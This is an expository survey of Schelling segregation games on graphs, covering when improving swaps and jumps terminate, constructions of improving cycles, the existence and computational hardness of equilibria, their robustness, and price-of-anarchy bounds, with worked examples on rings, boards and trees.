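Under the definition used by Kanellopoulos and colleagues, agents seek company as well as similarity, so they have reasons to move even if everyone is of the same type. Under the last definition, an agent with no neighbours does as well as one whose neighbours are all of its own type. Molitor uses this definition for agents whose utility falls once they have too many neighbours of their own type.

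*Schelling Games on Graphs* also considers agents whose utility is not the share of like neighbours but α times the number of like neighbours minus β times the number of unlike ones, where α and β are not negative. If both are 1, this is the local version of Sakoda's rule for groups that like themselves and dislike each other. An agent with three like neighbours and one unlike neighbour then has a utility of 2, and so does an agent with five like and three unlike, although their shares are 3/4 and 5/8. In a jump game with this utility, agents always stop moving eventually, whereas agents who care about shares may not.

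## Do improving moves always come to an end?

In some versions of the game, agents who move only when they gain may never settle down, because each move changes the surroundings of other agents, who may then make moves that undo the first one. Echzell and colleagues point out that Schelling's papers and the later simulation studies assumed that movement stops.

Each placement can be drawn as a point, with an arrow to every placement that one improving move can produce. Game theorists call this an improvement graph, as in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026). An equilibrium is a point that no arrow leaves. An *improving cycle* is a sequence of improving moves that returns to its starting placement. Because there are finitely many placements, improving moves can continue forever only if an improving cycle exists.

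A *potential function* assigns each placement a number that changes in the same direction with every improving move, so no placement can recur and there are no cycles. Conversely, every game without cycles has a potential function. One example is the length of the longest sequence of improving moves starting from a placement, which falls by at least one with each move.

A game with cycles may still be *weakly acyclic*, which means that from every placement at least one sequence of improving moves reaches an equilibrium. Agents who pick improving moves at random will then eventually reach one. If a game is not weakly acyclic, there is a starting placement from which no sequence of improving moves reaches an equilibrium, even if one exists.

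### Swaps between two types

If τ is at most 1/2, improving swaps between two types of agents always end, whatever the graph. Chauhan and colleagues proved this by showing that every improving swap reduces the number of *unlike edges*, the edges that join agents of different types.

Suppose x, of type A, and y, of type B, make an improving swap. Both must be discontent, since a content agent has nothing to gain. Let a and b be the numbers of like and unlike neighbours of x, and let c and d be the corresponding numbers for y. When τ ≤ 1/2, a discontent agent has more unlike neighbours than like ones, so b ≥ a + 1 and d ≥ c + 1.

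If x and y are not adjacent, b + d unlike edges touch them before the swap. Each agent then takes over the other's neighbours, so the like edges at both vertices become unlike and the unlike edges become like. After the swap, a + c unlike edges touch them. No other edge changes, so the number of unlike edges falls by

(b − a) + (d − c) ≥ 2

Adjacent agents need a separate argument, which the published proof leaves out. The edge between x and y is unlike both before and after the swap. Apart from that edge, the pair has (b − 1) + (d − 1) unlike edges before the swap and a + c afterwards. The number therefore falls by

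(b − a) + (d − c) − 2

This is zero only if b = a + 1 and d = c + 1, so that each agent has exactly one more unlike neighbour than like neighbours. Then x starts with a share of a/(2a + 1) and y with c/(2c + 1). After the swap, x has d − 1 = c like neighbours out of 2c + 1, so its share equals y's old share. By the same reasoning, y gets x's old share. They cannot both have gained, so the swap was not an improving move.

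Every improving swap therefore reduces the number of unlike edges by at least one. A graph with m edges has at most m unlike edges, so there can be at most m improving swaps, whatever their order. If agents care about everyone within w steps, the same proof works after adding an edge between every two vertices at most w steps apart, with m including the added edges.

The proof also shows that every improving swap reduces the number of edges between agents of different types. By this measure, improving swaps always increase segregation, even when agents have mild demands.

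### Any threshold on a regular graph

On a regular graph, swaps end for every τ. Each swap raises both agents' shares of like neighbours, and because all vertices have the same degree, each agent gains at least one like neighbour. The two agents are of different types, so no like edge joins them, and the number of like edges touching them is the sum of their like-neighbour counts. Each swap therefore raises the number of like edges by at least two. The graph has m edges, so there are at most m/2 swaps.

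A ring of eight agents with τ = 1/2 shows the count at work. The two ends of each row below are adjacent:

```
A B A B A B A B    8 unlike edges
B A A B A B A B    6, after the first and second agents swap
B A A A A B B B    2, after the fourth and seventh agents swap
```

At the start, no agent has a like neighbour. The first swap is between two adjacent agents and raises each one's share of like neighbours from 0 to 1/2. The second is between two agents who are not adjacent. It raises each one's share from 0 to 1 and leaves every agent content.

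The order of swaps affects which equilibrium the ring reaches. If the fifth and sixth agents had made the second swap instead, the result would have been B A A B B A A B, with four unlike edges. Each agent would have one like neighbour out of two, so this is also an equilibrium.

A wrapped board of 100 by 100 squares has 40,000 edges. If the board starts as an even random mixture, about half of these edges join unlike agents, so agents can make at most about 10,000 swaps.

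Echzell and colleagues extended the result for regular graphs to any number of types, using the one-versus-all share. The argument above covers this case because it relies only on counting neighbours of the same type.

### How swaps can go round in a circle

If degrees differ and τ is above 1/2, two agents can both raise their shares by swapping, even though their combined number of like neighbours falls. In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, τ is 6/7. One agent has five like neighbours out of seven, and another has two neighbours, both unlike. After they swap, the first has two like neighbours out of two and the second has two out of seven. Both shares have risen, but the pair's combined number of like neighbours has fallen from five to four, so the graph has one more unlike edge.

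Echzell and colleagues combined swaps of this sort into a cycle. Take τ = 3/4 and four vertices, P, Q, R and S, occupied by two As and two Bs. Every other agent is in a large group of its own type, where everyone is adjacent to everyone else, and has at most one unlike neighbour. These other agents are always content and never move. They give the four vertices the following fixed neighbours:

| Vertex | Fixed A neighbours | Fixed B neighbours | Also adjacent to | Degree |
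|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | R | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | none of the four | 8 |
| R | 6 | 8 | P and S | 16 |
| S | 4 | 3 | R | 8 |

The four agents start with an A on P, a B on Q, a B on R and an A on S, and then make four swaps:

| Types on P, Q, R, S | Swap | Share of the A | Share of the B | Change in unlike edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, A | P and Q | 1/3 to 3/8 | 5/8 to 2/3 | +1 |
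| B, A, B, A | Q and R | 3/8 to 7/16 | 9/16 to 5/8 | 0 |
| B, B, A, A | P and S | 5/8 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | +1 |
| A, B, A, B | R and S | 7/16 to 1/2 | 3/8 to 1/2 | −2 |

The last swap restores the original pattern of types. The two As have changed places, and so have the two Bs, but agents of the same type are interchangeable, so the same swaps can begin again.

Both agents gain from every swap, but no agent's gain lasts long. For example, in the first swap the B on Q moves to P, and its share rises to 2/3. In the second swap, an A replaces the B on R, and the share of the agent on P drops to 1/3. That agent took no part in the second swap and could not prevent it.

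At each stage, the swap in the table is the only improving one, so the agents cannot leave the cycle and the game is not weakly acyclic. Echzell and colleagues built such a cycle for every τ strictly between 1/2 and 1. As τ approaches 1/2, the cycle needs more fixed neighbours to keep each agent's share below τ just before it swaps.

### Boards with edges

Schelling's board is not regular, because squares at its edge have fewer neighbours than those inside. In *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games*, Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2020) studied full boards of this kind with τ = 1 and found a cycle of four improving swaps among agents on a corner square, a side square and two interior squares. In the first swap, the utility of the agent on the side square rises from 3/5 to 5/8, and that of its partner on an interior square rises from 3/8 to 2/5. In the second, the utility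 of the agent in the corner rises from 1/3 to 3/8, and that of its partner rises from 5/8 to 2/3. Two more swaps with the same gains restore the original pattern.

The cycle also exists at lower thresholds. A move is improving if the agent is below its threshold and its share rises, so raising τ can only add improving moves. A cycle at one threshold is therefore also a cycle at every higher one. In this cycle no agent has a share above 5/8 before it swaps, so the cycle exists for every τ above 5/8. On the same board, swaps always end when τ is at most 1/2, so the threshold above which cycles exist lies between 1/2 and 5/8. A failure of weak acyclicity at one threshold need not carry over to higher ones, because the extra moves may offer a way out of a cycle.

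Bilò and colleagues proved that if no two degrees differ by more than one, at most m swaps can take place, even with τ = 1 and any number of types. This covers a road with two ends. The result does not extend to every graph whose degrees differ by two, since *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (2019) gives such a tree with no swap equilibrium.

On a board where squares are neighbours only if they share a side, degrees can also differ by two, but swaps still end. A swap can leave the number of like edges unchanged only in special cases, such as when a corner agent with no like neighbours changes places with an interior agent that has three out of four. The two agents have three like neighbours in total before the swap (0 + 3) and three after it (2 + 1). This cannot happen again at that corner until the agents next to it are replaced, which requires a swap that raises the number of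 like edges. Bilò and colleagues concluded that the number of swaps is at most proportional to nm, where n is the number of squares.

On the eight-neighbour board with edges, swaps between two types also come to an end if only adjacent agents may trade places. Some of these swaps increase the number of unlike neighbouring pairs. For example, a corner agent with no like neighbours may swap with an adjacent interior agent that has five like neighbours out of eight, which reduces their combined like neighbours from five to four. Bilò and colleagues showed, through a long case analysis, that before this can happen again at the same corner, other swaps must more than make up for the loss.

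### More than two types

With three or more types, swaps can cycle on irregular graphs even when τ is at most 1/2. The proof for two types relied on a discontent agent having more neighbours of the other type than of its own. With three types, most of its neighbours may belong to a type not involved in the swap.

Echzell and colleagues used this to build a cycle for every τ from just above 0 to 1/2. Many of the movers' neighbours are of a third type, which keeps the shares low enough that the swaps are still improving when τ is small. In the version for τ = 1/2, one swap raises an agent from 1/8 to 3/16 and its partner from 5/16 to 3/8. Only one improving swap is available at each stage, so this game is not weakly acyclic either.

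If agents compare their own type only with the largest other group around them, swaps can cycle on some regular graphs too, at thresholds of 6/Δ or more. At thresholds up to 1/Δ, swaps always end, because a single like neighbour makes an agent content. Two adjacent agents of the same type keep each other content for good, so each agent swaps at most once. Echzell and colleagues left open whether swaps can cycle at thresholds between 1/Δ and 6/Δ.

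### Jumps

Chauhan and colleagues proved that jumps on a ring always end when agents look one step each way, and conjectured that they always end on other graphs too. Echzell and colleagues disproved the conjecture a year later. The difficulty is that an agent can raise its share of like neighbours by moving to a place with fewer neighbours, even if it has fewer like neighbours there.

This cannot happen when the threshold is low enough. Suppose that no vertex has more than Δ neighbours and that τ is at most 2/Δ. An agent with two like neighbours has a share of at least 2/Δ, so it is content. An agent that jumps therefore has at most one like neighbour, and it will not move to a place where it has none, because its utility there would be 0. This leaves two possibilities:

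- It gains like neighbours, and the number of like edges rises.
- It has exactly one like neighbour both before and after. Its share can then rise only if it has fewer unlike neighbours, so the number of unlike edges falls.

The number of like edges never falls, and whenever it stays the same, the number of unlike edges falls. So no placement can recur, and the jumps must end.

Echzell and colleagues proved this for Δ-regular graphs with a single potential function, which also limits the number of jumps. Each unlike edge counts as 1, each edge between an agent and an empty vertex counts as c, and all other edges count as 0. The weight c lies between 1/2 − 1/(2Δ) and 1/2. If a jump gives the agent g more like neighbours and h more empty places around it, the total falls by

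g + (1 − 2c)h

If g is at least 1, this is positive even if h is −Δ, since (1 − 2c)Δ is less than 1. If g is 0, then h is at least 1, and the total also falls. Choosing c so that 1 − 2c = 1/(Δ + 1) makes every jump lower the total by at least 1/(Δ + 1). Since the total starts at no more than m, there are at most (Δ + 1)m jumps. For a fixed degree, this is proportional to m, the bound Echzell and colleagues give.

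On a ring, 2/Δ is 1, so the guarantee covers every threshold. It covers thresholds up to 1/2 on a board with four neighbours per square, and up to 1/4 on one with eight. The argument about like and unlike edges depends only on the maximum degree, so it also applies to boards with borders, where some squares have fewer neighbours.

For every τ above 2/Δ, Echzell and colleagues constructed a Δ-regular graph on which jumps can cycle. An agent whose share of like neighbours is 2/Δ jumps to a better place, which isolates an agent of its own type. The isolated agent then jumps to a place with one like neighbour. Two more jumps of the same kind restore the pattern.

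On general graphs, no positive threshold guarantees that jumps end. For each τ between 0 and 1, Echzell and colleagues found a graph with a single empty vertex on which the agents can only jump in a cycle. The graph has four agents of one type and 2x + 1 of the other. Agents in the larger group are all adjacent to one another and always content. The construction works whenever x exceeds both 2/τ and 1/(1 − τ). For τ = 1/10, for example, 43 agents in the larger group are enough. This does not contradict the guarantee for low thresholds, because a lower τ requires a graph with higher degrees.

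At every stage of this cycle, only one agent can improve, and it has only one improving jump. Lenzner notes that this also makes it a cycle of best moves. Requiring agents to choose the best available place, rather than any better one, would therefore not prevent the cycle.

### The wrapped eight-neighbour board

The construction for regular graphs does not show that jumps can cycle on a checkerboard. With Δ = 8, it uses groups of six mutually adjacent vertices, but an ordinary wrapped board has at most four mutually adjacent squares, in a two-by-two block.

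A different cycle does fit on the board. It uses two separate copies of this block, where dots are empty squares:

```
A  B  B  .
B  X  B  .
B  B  W  .
.  .  .  .
```

Call the corresponding squares in the second copy X′ and W′. At the start, As occupy X, W and X′, and W′ is empty. The As then make four jumps:

1. The A on X has two like neighbours out of eight. It jumps to W′, where its neighbours are the A on X′ and two Bs, and its share rises from 1/4 to 1/3.
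2. The A on W now has only two Bs as neighbours. It jumps to X, next to the fixed A and six Bs, and its share rises from 0 to 1/7.
3. The A on X′ has two like neighbours out of eight. It jumps to W, and its share rises from 1/4 to 1/3.
4. The A on W′ now has only two Bs as neighbours. It jumps to X′, and its share rises from 0 to 1/7.

Now X, W and X′ again hold As, and W′ is empty. All four jumps are improving for every τ above 1/4, so the guarantee for thresholds up to 1/4 cannot be extended to higher ones on this board. Other agents may have improving moves along the way, so the cycle shows that movement can continue forever but not that it must.

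Schelling's own agents would not complete this cycle, because they move only to places that satisfy them, and a share of 1/7 is too low for any τ above 1/4. The cycle requires discontent agents to accept a place that is better than their current one but still does not satisfy them.

Agents who jump to random empty squares, whether better or not, can escape a cycle of improving moves, but the process may still never stop. If τ = 1 and only one square is empty, some A is always next to some B, so at least two agents are always discontent. This contradicts Rifaki's argument that on a grid with at least one empty square, the process stops with probability 1 at every threshold. The proof separates the two types with an empty row or column, which one empty square cannot provide. In Rifaki's simulations on 80 by 80 boards with τ up to 0.3, the process stopped within about 20 rounds, with every discontent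 agent relocating once in each round.

### How many moves it takes in practice

The upper bounds allow for the worst possible order of moves, so typical runs could be much shorter. Echzell and colleagues tested this in versions of the game where movement must end. They used boards of up to 300 by 300 squares, with wrapped edges and eight neighbours per square, and random graphs of the same size in which every vertex had eight neighbours. They ran each setting from 100 random starting placements with equal numbers of the two types, and left 6% of places empty in the jump games. Discontent agents took turns in random order, and each tried places at random until it found an improving move.

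The number of moves grew in proportion to the number of edges, m. The theoretical bounds therefore describe how the number of moves grows with the size of the city, although the actual number can be a much smaller multiple of m. Agents settled faster on the random graphs than on the boards. Since all vertices had the same degree in both, Echzell and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the board affects the speed.

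### When agents also have favourite places

When agents have favourite vertices, even a content agent may move if this brings it closer to its favourite and it stays content.

Such moves can increase the number of unlike edges. Suppose τ is 0.3 on a wrapped eight-neighbour board, and a non-adjacent A and B each have five like neighbours out of eight. If they swap, each has three out of eight and is still content. If the swap also brings both closer to their favourite vertices, both will agree to it, although it adds four unlike edges.

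Chauhan and colleagues showed that improving swaps on regular graphs still come to an end in two cases. In the first, which covers every τ, all agents have the same favourite vertex. Two content agents then never swap, because one could get closer to that vertex only by moving the other further away. Every swap therefore involves at least one discontent agent, and the number of unlike edges falls as before.

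If agents have different favourites, the proof requires τ to be at least 1/2. Two content agents of different types can then swap only if τ is exactly 1/2 and each has exactly half like neighbours. Such a swap leaves the number of unlike edges unchanged but reduces the total distance to favourite vertices. The potential function is therefore a pair of numbers, the number of unlike edges and the total distance, and the second matters only when the first is unchanged. For τ below 1/2, Chauhan and colleagues proved that swapping always ends when the graph is a ring and each agent's neighbours are the two agents beside it, and they conjectured that the same is true in general.

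Jumps are less certain to end, even if everyone has the same favourite vertex. On an eight-neighbour grid, Chauhan and colleagues found one cycle of six jumps for 1/3 < τ ≤ 1/2 and another for 1/2 < τ ≤ 2/3. In the first, a discontent agent moves to a place where it is content but further from the favourite vertex. Two content agents of the other type then move closer to that vertex. The first agent would now be content in its old place, which is closer to the favourite, so it returns. Its return makes one of the other two discontent, and both go back to where they started.

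## When does an equilibrium exist, and how hard is it to find?

An equilibrium can exist even where improving moves may go on forever. On a full checkerboard with edges and eight neighbours per square, agents with τ = 1 can make a series of swaps that returns them to their starting arrangement. But if the board has an even width of at least four squares, filling the left half with As and the right half with Bs gives an equilibrium. An agent beside the boundary between the types has five like neighbours out of eight, or three out of five in the top or bottom row. Everyone's share is at least 1/2, so no two shares add up to less than 1 and nobody swaps. Bilò and colleagues proved that this kind of board has a swap equilibrium for any numbers of the two types. On some other graphs no equilibrium exists, so agents keep moving wherever they start.

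Most existence results assume a threshold of τ = 1. An equilibrium at τ = 1 is also an equilibrium at every lower threshold, but a proof that no equilibrium exists at τ = 1 may not hold at lower thresholds, because lowering the threshold removes some improving moves.

### A tree with no swap equilibrium

*Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* gives an example with five As and five Bs on a tree of ten vertices:

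```
             r
      /      |      \
     x       y       z
    / \     / \     / \
   o   o   o   o   o   o
```

At least two of x, y and z hold agents of the same type. Call that type A, and suppose the two vertices are x and y. Whatever the rest of the placement, two agents can make an improving swap:

1. Suppose x and y each have a B on at least one of the leaves below them. The A on x swaps with a B below y. The A's share rises from at most 2/3 to 1, because its only neighbour is now the A on y. The B's share rises from 0, because it now has a B on a leaf below it.
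2. Otherwise one of the two, say x, has As on both its leaves. Together with x and y, that makes four As, so at least one leaf below y holds a B. If the root r also holds a B, the A on x swaps with the B below y. The A's share rises from 2/3 to 1, and the B's from 0 to 1/3.
3. If r holds an A instead, that is the fifth A, and Bs hold all the other vertices. The A on r has a share of 2/3, since z holds a B. It swaps with a B below y, and again the shares rise from 2/3 to 1 and from 0 to 1/3.

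In each swap, the A starts with a share of at most 2/3, so the argument works for every τ above 2/3. At τ = 2/3, the placement in step 3 becomes an equilibrium, because the only discontent agents are the A on y and the two Bs below it, and the A would have no like neighbour after swapping with either B.

A similar tree has no jump equilibrium. *Schelling Games on Graphs* attaches one extra vertex, the end, to a hub with three branches. Each branch is a vertex with two leaves below it, which makes eleven vertices for five As and five Bs. What happens depends on which vertex is empty:

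- **The end.** Suppose the hub holds an A. The other four As cannot exactly fill branches of three vertices, so some branch contains an A next to a B. That A jumps to the end, where its only neighbour is the A on the hub.
- **The hub.** The agent on the end, say an A, has no neighbours. If an A is at the top of any branch, the agent on the end jumps to the hub to join it. If not, the other four As are all on leaves below Bs, and any of them gains by jumping to the hub, next to the A on the end.
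- **The top of a branch.** The two agents below it have no neighbours. If they are the same type, either gains by jumping to the empty vertex. If they differ, one of them matches the agent on the hub, and that one jumps.
- **A leaf.** Suppose the vertex above it holds an A. Some other A must have a B neighbour. Otherwise As would fill at least nine vertices if the hub held an A, and at most two if it held a B. An A with a B neighbour gains by jumping to the empty leaf, where its share is 1.

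This argument also works for every τ above 2/3, because an agent with a share of at most 2/3 can always make one of these jumps. *Schelling Games on Graphs* also gives trees without equilibria for every larger number of types. These examples refute a theorem by Chauhan and colleagues that both games have equilibria on every graph when agents have no favourite places.

### Where equilibria always exist

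| Graph | Swap equilibrium at τ = 1 | Jump equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Always | Always |
| Path or ring | Always | Always |
| Other regular graphs | Always | Guaranteed for τ ≤ 2/Δ |
| Board with edges, four neighbours | Always | Guaranteed for τ ≤ 1/2 |
| Board with edges, eight neighbours | Always, with two types | Guaranteed for τ ≤ 1/4 |
| Trees in general | Not always | Not always |

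Several of these guarantees hold because agents must eventually stop moving, but equilibria on stars, paths and rings are also easy to construct. On a star, where one central vertex is joined to all the others, every full placement is a swap equilibrium. If the central agent swapped with an unlike agent, its only neighbour would be that agent, so it would gain nothing. Any placement with an agent at the centre is also a jump equilibrium, because an agent that left the centre would have no neighbours.

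On a path, the A agents can fill one end and the B agents the other, with any empty places between them. On a ring with one empty place, each type can form a single run, with the empty place between the runs on one side. Agents where the runs touch have a share of 1/2, and moving to the empty place would give them at most 1/2, because it lies between an A and a B. *Schelling Games on Graphs* proves that equilibria exist on stars, paths and rings even when a network of friendships replaces the types.

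For jump games on boards, the proofs guarantee an equilibrium only at the thresholds in the table, but one can exist at other thresholds too. With enough empty squares, As and Bs can form two blocks that do not touch. Everyone's share is then 1, so the placement is an equilibrium at every threshold.

A swap equilibrium can also exist when vertices have unequal degrees. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) studies agents who form groups and care only about who else is in their own group. One of its lemmas covers Schelling agents with τ = 1 on a graph made of separate *cliques*, sets of vertices that are all adjacent to one another. Cliques of different sizes give their vertices different degrees. When two agents from different cliques swap, the total utility of all agents rises by twice the two agents' combined gain, so improving swaps must end. In the ten-vertex tree, by contrast, neighbourhoods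 overlap only partly, and a swap can reduce the other agents' total utility by more than the two swappers gain.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

A computer can check whether a placement is an equilibrium just by trying every possible swap or jump. Finding an equilibrium is harder because there are so many placements to consider. For example, 50 As and 50 Bs can fill 100 vertices in about 10²⁹ ways.

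*Schelling Games on Graphs* gives an algorithm that avoids this search when the graph is a tree. Each branch of a tree meets the rest at a single vertex, so the algorithm can work from the leaves to the root, building a table for each branch from the tables of the smaller branches below it. The table at the root shows whether an equilibrium exists. For n agents of k types, the running time is polynomial in nᵏ, so it is polynomial in n for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

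Deciding whether an equilibrium exists on a general graph is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every graph unless P = NP.

*Schelling Games on Graphs* first proved this for games that include stubborn agents, who never move. The proof turns the problem of finding a clique of a given size in a graph H into a question about equilibria. To look for a clique of five, for example, it builds a jump game with five As that can move. All the other agents are stubborn, and the free vertices are in three areas:

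- **A copy of H.** Each vertex is also adjacent to three stubborn Bs. If the five As occupy a clique, each has four like neighbours out of seven, a share of about 0.57.
- **A refuge.** It has only three free vertices, each adjacent to eleven stubborn As and nine stubborn Bs, so each offers a share of 0.55.
- **A trap.** It has three free vertices, x, y and z, and no agent there can have a share above 1/2.

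If H contains a clique of five, the As can occupy it, and none of them can gain by leaving. If it does not, then whenever there are As in the copy of H, at least one of them has at most three like neighbours alongside its three B neighbours. Its share of like neighbours is therefore at most 1/2, and it will jump to the refuge if there is room. Once the refuge is full, two As remain. They could have a share of at most 1/4 in the copy of H, but they can always get at least 1/3 in the trap, so both end up there.

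They cannot settle there. The vertices x and y are adjacent, and stubborn neighbours set the other shares:

| Occupied vertices | Improving jump | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | from y to z | 42/122 to 5/12 |
| x and z | from x to y | 1/3 to 41/121 |
| y and z | from z to x | 5/12 to 1/2 |

The third jump puts the agents back on x and y. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when H contains a clique of five. The same construction works for larger cliques, so a fast test for equilibria would also be a fast test for cliques. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard when that size can grow with the graph. Every improving move in the argument starts from a share of at most 1/2, so the argument applies to every τ above 1/2.

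The proof for swap games uses the ten-vertex tree to rule out an equilibrium when H has no clique of the required size. In that case, any equilibrium would have to leave five As and five Bs on the tree. Stubborn neighbours keep the shares there close to 1/2, but the tree remains unstable.

### Hardness without stubborn agents

Both proofs use stubborn agents to keep the neighbourhoods fixed. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues showed in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* that the problem remains NP-complete when every agent can move, for both swaps and jumps at τ = 1.

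Each stubborn agent in the original proof can be replaced with an ordinary one by attaching many leaves to its vertex. If agents of its own type fill these leaves, more than Δ/(Δ + 1) of its neighbors share its type, where Δ is the largest degree in the original graph. The original proof can be arranged so that every vertex open to moving agents is next to stubborn agents of both types. At most (Δ − 1)/Δ of the neighbors there would share the replacement agent's type, so it has no reason to move.

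The proof must also rule out equilibria in which agents of the wrong type occupy these vertices. In the swap version, the vertices meant for As are the centres of stars, with many extra stars added, and all the centres are adjacent to one another. Each star has one fewer vertex than there are Bs. If Bs occupy part of this area without exactly filling one star, agents of different types share a star, and some agents can make an improving swap. If the Bs exactly fill one star, a single B remains outside it. The B at the centre of the star has so many A neighbours that it gains by swapping with an A next to the B outside, and that A gains too. Therefore, only As occupy this area in any equilibrium. A related argument shows that the Bs stay in their own area. The proof for the jump version is similar but must also show that none of these vertices stays empty.

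Equilibria are hard to find on general graphs but easy to construct on some, such as a board. The general hardness means there is unlikely to be a simple test for whether a graph has an equilibrium. It also means that agents following simple rules can't be relied on to find an equilibrium quickly whenever one exists, because a computer could then solve the problem quickly by simulating them.

Kreisel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a swap equilibrium exists on graphs where every non-leaf vertex has at least as many leaf neighbours as other neighbours. They described exactly what swap equilibria look like on these graphs. The ten-vertex tree is outside this class because its root has three neighbours, none of which is a leaf.

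### When only neighbours can swap

If only adjacent agents may swap, every tree has an equilibrium, for any number of types. Bilò and colleagues constructed one by placing the agents one type at a time, filling each vertex only after all the vertices below it. The agents below any given agent are then of its own type or a type placed earlier.

Suppose an agent considers swapping with an agent of an earlier type directly below it. Its new neighbours would be the agent it swapped with and the agents below its new vertex. None of them would be of its own type, so it refuses.

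On the ten-vertex tree, this method can place As on x, its two leaves and the two leaves below y, and Bs everywhere else. No two neighbours will swap. The B on the root and an A below y would both gain from trading places, but they are not adjacent.

In 2020, Bilò and colleagues asked whether such local equilibria exist on every graph and whether local swaps always end. They knew of no counterexamples, and extensive simulations suggested that the answer to both questions might be yes. Neither question appears to have been settled in general since, but for two types and τ ≤ 1/2 the answer to both is yes, because even unrestricted swaps must end.

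Restricting swaps to neighbours does not guarantee an equilibrium in every model. *Neighborhood Stability in Assignments on Graphs* (Aziz, Lisowski and colleagues, 2024) studied a related seating problem, in which each agent likes some of the others and wants as many of them as possible in adjacent seats. In one example, six agents fill two groups of three seats, and each seat is adjacent to all three seats in the other group. Whatever the arrangement, two adjacent agents want to swap. On paths and rings, however, a stable arrangement always exists, and Aziz and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

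In the six-agent example, each agent likes one agent who likes it back and another who does not. The example depends on this one-sided liking, so it does not answer the question about Schelling agents, since liking between agents of the same type is mutual. When all liking is mutual, the seating problem always has a stable arrangement. The remaining difficulty in Schelling's game is that agents care about the share of their neighbors who are of their own type, not the number.

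### How easily an equilibrium breaks

A household may leave a city without anyone replacing it, or two households may lose contact. Kreisel and colleagues modelled these changes by deleting vertices or edges from the graph. The *edge-robustness* of an equilibrium is the largest number r such that it survives the deletion of any r or fewer edges. *Vertex-robustness* is defined in the same way. They calculated both for swap equilibria at τ = 1, assuming that there are at least a few agents of each type:

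| Graph | Edge-robustness | Vertex-robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | 0 | All vertices |
| Ring | 0 | 0 |
| Path | From 0 to all edges, depending on the equilibrium | From 0 to all vertices, depending on the equilibrium |
| Board with edges, four neighbours | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

On a clique, every placement is an equilibrium because all agents are adjacent to one another. Deleting vertices leaves a smaller clique, so the placement remains an equilibrium. But deleting a single edge between two agents of the same type can break the equilibrium. With three As and three Bs, each agent's share of same-type neighbors is initially 2/5. If two of the As lose the edge between them, their shares fall to 1/4. One of them can then swap with a B, which raises the A's share to 2/5 and the B's from 2/5 to 1/2.

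On a path, robustness depends on the arrangement:

```
A A A A B B    survives any deletions
A A B B A A    fails if the first edge is deleted
```

In the first row, only the two agents at the boundary can ever have unlike neighbours, and neither would have a like neighbour after swapping. In the second row, deleting the first edge leaves the second A with a B as its only neighbour. This A swaps with the B in fourth place, which raises the A's share of like neighbours from 0 to 1/2 and the B's from 1/2 to 1.

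On a board of at least four by four squares with at least five agents of each type, two well-chosen deletions can break any swap equilibrium. If As fill one half of the board and Bs the other, the equilibrium survives any single deletion. If As fill the first column and the columns at the far side, with Bs between them, one deletion can break it. The A in a corner of the first column has only one like neighbour, and once it loses that neighbour, it can swap with a B next to the As on the far side.

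Leaves can make equilibria more robust. Suppose every non-leaf vertex has at least α more leaf neighbours than non-leaf neighbours. Kreisel and colleagues proved that every swap equilibrium on such a graph survives the deletion of any α edges or any α vertices. They also proved that an equilibrium always exists if the non-leaf vertices form a path.

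## How far do equilibria fall short of the best placement?

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by moving, but many may still be badly off. Measuring the shortfall requires a score for placements. One score is *total utility*, the sum of all agents' utilities, which for τ = 1 is the sum of their like-neighbour shares. Another is the number of content agents. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* added the *degree of integration*, the number of agents with at least one neighbour of another type.

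These scores can rank the same placements very differently. Here are four ways to arrange six As and six Bs on a ring of twelve, where the two ends of each row are adjacent:

```
Blocks        A A A A A A B B B B B B
Stray pair    A B A A A A A B B B B B
Pairs         A A B B A A B B A A B B
Alternating   A B A B A B A B A B A B
```

| Placement | Total utility, τ = 1 | Content agents, τ = 1/2 | Degree of integration |
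|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Stray pair | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Pairs | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Blocks has the lowest degree of integration and, with τ = 1, the highest total utility. With τ = 1/2, Blocks and Pairs both have a total utility of 6, because agents gain nothing from a share of like neighbours above one half. The degree of integration is a crude measure, since it is the same for Pairs and Alternating even though agents in Alternating have no like neighbours.

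### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

The *price of anarchy* is the best possible total utility divided by the total utility of the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium used achieves the best possible total utility. For a class of games, each term refers to the largest ratio that any game in the class can have.

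On the ring of twelve with τ = 1, Blocks and Pairs are both swap equilibria. Blocks has the highest total of any placement, so the price of stability is 10/10 = 1. Bilò and colleagues showed that in any swap equilibrium on a ring with at least two agents of each type, every agent has a neighbour of its own type. Each run therefore contains at least two agents, so the six As form at most three runs. This makes Pairs the worst equilibrium and the price of anarchy 10/6, or 5/3. If the score is the degree of integration, Pairs becomes the best equilibrium and Blocks the worst. The price of stability is still 1, but the price of anarchy is 12/4 = 3.

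The loss can be far greater on other graphs. On a star, every full placement is a swap equilibrium. With 98 As and two Bs, the total utility is about 98 if an A is at the centre, but only about 1.01 if a B is, because every A then has a share of 0. The price of anarchy is 97, while the price of stability is 1. *Schelling Games on Graphs* gives a price of anarchy of n − 3 for a star with n agents, two of them Bs. If there were only one B, placing it at the centre would reduce the total to 0 and make the ratio infinite. Most of the bounds below therefore assume a connected graph and at least two agents of each type.

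### Why equal groups lose at most about half

If the two types have equal numbers, every swap equilibrium at τ = 1 has at least roughly half the best total, whatever the graph. Bilò and colleagues proved this by pairing agents. In an equilibrium, the shares of any non-adjacent A and B add up to at least 1, since otherwise the two would swap.

Let a be the size of the smaller group and b that of the larger. Pair as many As as possible with Bs that are not adjacent to them. If x As are left over, each must be adjacent to every leftover B, because otherwise another pair would be possible. Every leftover agent therefore has at least x neighbours, so by the equilibrium condition for adjacent agents, a leftover A and a leftover B have a combined share of at least 1 − 1/x. The x leftover pairs together contribute at least x − 1, so the total utility is at least a − 1.

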